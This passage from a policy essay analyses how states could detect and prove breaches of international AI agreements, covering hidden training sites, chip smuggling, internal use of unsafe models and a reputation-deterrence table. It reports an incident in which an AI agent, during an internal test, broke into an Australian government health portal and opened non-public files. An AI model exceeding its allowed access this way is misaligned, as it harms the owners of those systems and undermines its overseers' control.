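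There seem to be no published estimates of how often anyone would detect such a breach. In peacetime the chance is probably low, because the system would hardly ever be used, and a breach could go undiscovered until the next war. The temptation to break the pledge is also low in peacetime. It rises once fighting starts, when a few seconds may save a ship and a government is unlikely to care much about being believed in later disputes.

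### A promise not to use a dangerous system internally

An AI company can use a new model in its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. A state might promise that its companies and agencies will not use a model this way if it has failed a safety test. Outsiders could not detect a breach by watching for public releases, because the promise covers unreleased models. Power readings would not help much either, because they can distinguish training from inference but not a forbidden model's inference from a permitted model's. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much.

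Other governments would therefore depend on people inside the laboratory to reveal a breach. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check limits on AI research, some meant to uncover covert projects and others to monitor organisations already declared high-risk. Its ranking of them rests on an informal judgement of cost and benefit and includes no detection rates. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants AI companies to publish how far they have automated their own research, and wants Congress to pass laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Such laws would make American laboratories more transparent but would not protect Chinese engineers, so Washington could prove its own honesty without learning much about Beijing's.

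An accident in 2026 illustrates the delays. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The agent was looking up public spending on medicines in an internal test, and it opened files that were not public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government it had noticed the activity in August. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal. This was a company's accident, not a state's broken pledge.

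Some of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the breach. The company said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", and then it sent its warning to a public mailbox. The agency took five more days to alert the national cyber security centre, and Prime Minister Albanese told the public on 23 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts released later showed further delays and worries in Canberra. The portal's own defences never raised an alarm. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

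A state's breach could take much longer than twelve weeks to discover. OpenAI had records of what its agent had done, looked for misbehaviour and reported what it found, whereas a cheating government would have the same records and every reason to keep them secret. But discovery could also come sooner, because intelligence services watch a rival's AI programme far more closely than anyone watched a statistics portal. The case shows that a victim may learn of a break-in only because the other side reports it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before Washington and Beijing could notify each other of serious incidents, each would need domestic rules that make companies report them.

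### Accusing the right party, with evidence others can check

Someone who discovers a breach still has to show who was responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet and Australia had found the intrusion itself, investigators would have had to work out whose agent it was and whether anyone had ordered it to break in. A forbidden training run in a private company's data centre would raise the same question, because the government could say, perhaps truthfully, that the company had broken the law. Mahmood argued in testimony that aggressive methods of acquiring American AI would eventually need substantial support from China's security services, but OpenAI's memo accused companies. Even if everything in the memo is true, it is little evidence of whether the Chinese government keeps its promises.

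False accusations are more of a danger when breaches are rare. Suppose analysts screen 1,000 large industrial sites, one of which hides an illegal cluster. Their method always flags the real one and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. That leaves 21 suspects, 20 of them innocent, so a government that publicly accused any one owner would almost certainly be wrong. A right to inspect sites quietly would let the government clear the innocent ones first. Without it, governments must choose between accusing on weak evidence and saying nothing. American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 show how long a wrong accusation can damage the accuser's credibility.

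The strongest evidence is often the hardest to publish. A recording from inside a laboratory may prove a breach but also identify the person who made it. According to a report Perrigo describes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Chinese spies could penetrate any of the new American AI data centres. If so, China may already be able to check what American companies do, but it could not publish proof of a breach without admitting to the espionage and probably losing its access. OpenAI has a similar but smaller problem when it accuses other companies of distillation, because the records that would prove the charge could also show those companies how it caught them.

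Evidence from public sources avoids this difficulty. In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 of the chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025. Anyone with the same records can check these findings. But they appeared between eight months and about three years after the events, and they cover a tiny part of the smuggling Epoch AI estimates. An accuser may therefore have to choose between good evidence it cannot show and thinner evidence it can publish only much later.

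An international inspectorate could reduce the problem by collecting evidence under rules both sides had accepted. To monitor a training limit, it might publish power readings from a declared site without revealing a human source. It would help much less with military decisions, where the evidence itself is secret.

### What a reputation could outweigh

We can put these chances into the earlier condition, under which honesty is worthwhile if the gain from cheating is no more than (d − f) × R. In the table, each period is one year and R, the value of the reputation, stays at 0.11. The value of d is the chance that somebody notices a breach multiplied by the chance that others are then convinced, and f is the chance of a false accusation, set at 2 to 5 percent a year.

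| Breach | Somebody notices within a year | Others are then convinced | Largest yearly gain that honesty outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at a hidden site of about 100,000 H100s | 60–90% | 80–90% | 0.047–0.087 |
| Training at a hidden site below about 10,000 H100s | 10–40% | 60–80% | 0.001–0.033 |
| Force used without a human decision | 5–20% | 20–50% | 0–0.009 |
| Internal use of a dangerous system | 10–40% | 30–70% | 0–0.029 |

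All the percentages are guesses. The first two rows have some support, because satellites find big sites more easily than small ones and investigators have documented somewhere between a fifth and nearly all of the chips smuggled into China. The other two rows are based only on the reasoning above about what outsiders can see. R is also a guess, because it comes from a model of territorial threats. The table leaves out training in monitored data centres, where the power-meter result suggests a breach would rarely stay hidden for a year.

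Reputation would deter a breach that gains 0.03 a year, the example used for earlier pledges, at a very large hidden site throughout the guessed range. At a small site it would do so only near the top of the range, and for the other two pledges it never would. At the bottom of those two pledges' ranges, the largest gain it can deter is zero, because others would blame an honest state at least as often as a cheat. If being believed during AI accidents raised R from 0.11 to 0.20, every figure in the last column would rise by about 80 percent. Reputation could then deter internal use that gains 0.03 a year, but only in the upper half of the range for that pledge.

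### Discovery against the pace of AI

The table fits a trained model badly because the owner keeps the model after discovery, as with the finished weapon considered earlier. The relevant measure is therefore the chance of discovery before the project succeeds, which depends on how long the project takes.

For the small hidden site, the guesses for d, the chance of discovery, range from 6 to 32 percent a year. If that chance is the same every year, the probability that others discover the project before it is finished is 12 to 54 percent for a two-year project and 46 to 98 percent for a ten-year one. Slowing a secret project can therefore matter as much as watching it more closely.

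Supporters of Plan A count on a broken pledge being found in time to respond. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, says that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. He reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a state training on the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Without any agreement, he thinks AI could go from roughly its present state to superintelligence in a year or two. These are forecasts by people who favour the plan, and they depend on assumptions about how much hidden researchers could learn from published work. If the decade estimate is right, there would still be time to respond to a secret project discovered after a year or two, but if the project needed only that long, the agreement would fail.

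Technical progress also makes cheating easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A cluster as powerful as 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts today. At that rate, in about five and a half years new chips could do the same work on 10 megawatts, the limit of reliable satellite detection. A cheat would need new chips to exploit this, which is why Koopmanschap and Barten emphasize tracking production so much. But better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed, and tracking chips doesn't address that.

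The agreement might not last long enough for a breach to be found. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's own analysis gives a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. His broader objection is that being able to detect a breach does not make governments willing to sign or enforce a deal. A cheater could keep its hidden chips running until the agreement fell apart and might never be accused.

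Internal use leaves the least time for discovery, because it needs no secret construction and can begin the day a model is ready. If the model speeds up research on its successor, a delay like the one in the Medicare case could give the cheating state twelve weeks of faster work before anyone complained. If the evidence were published afterward, the state would lose some credibility but keep whatever its researchers had learned.
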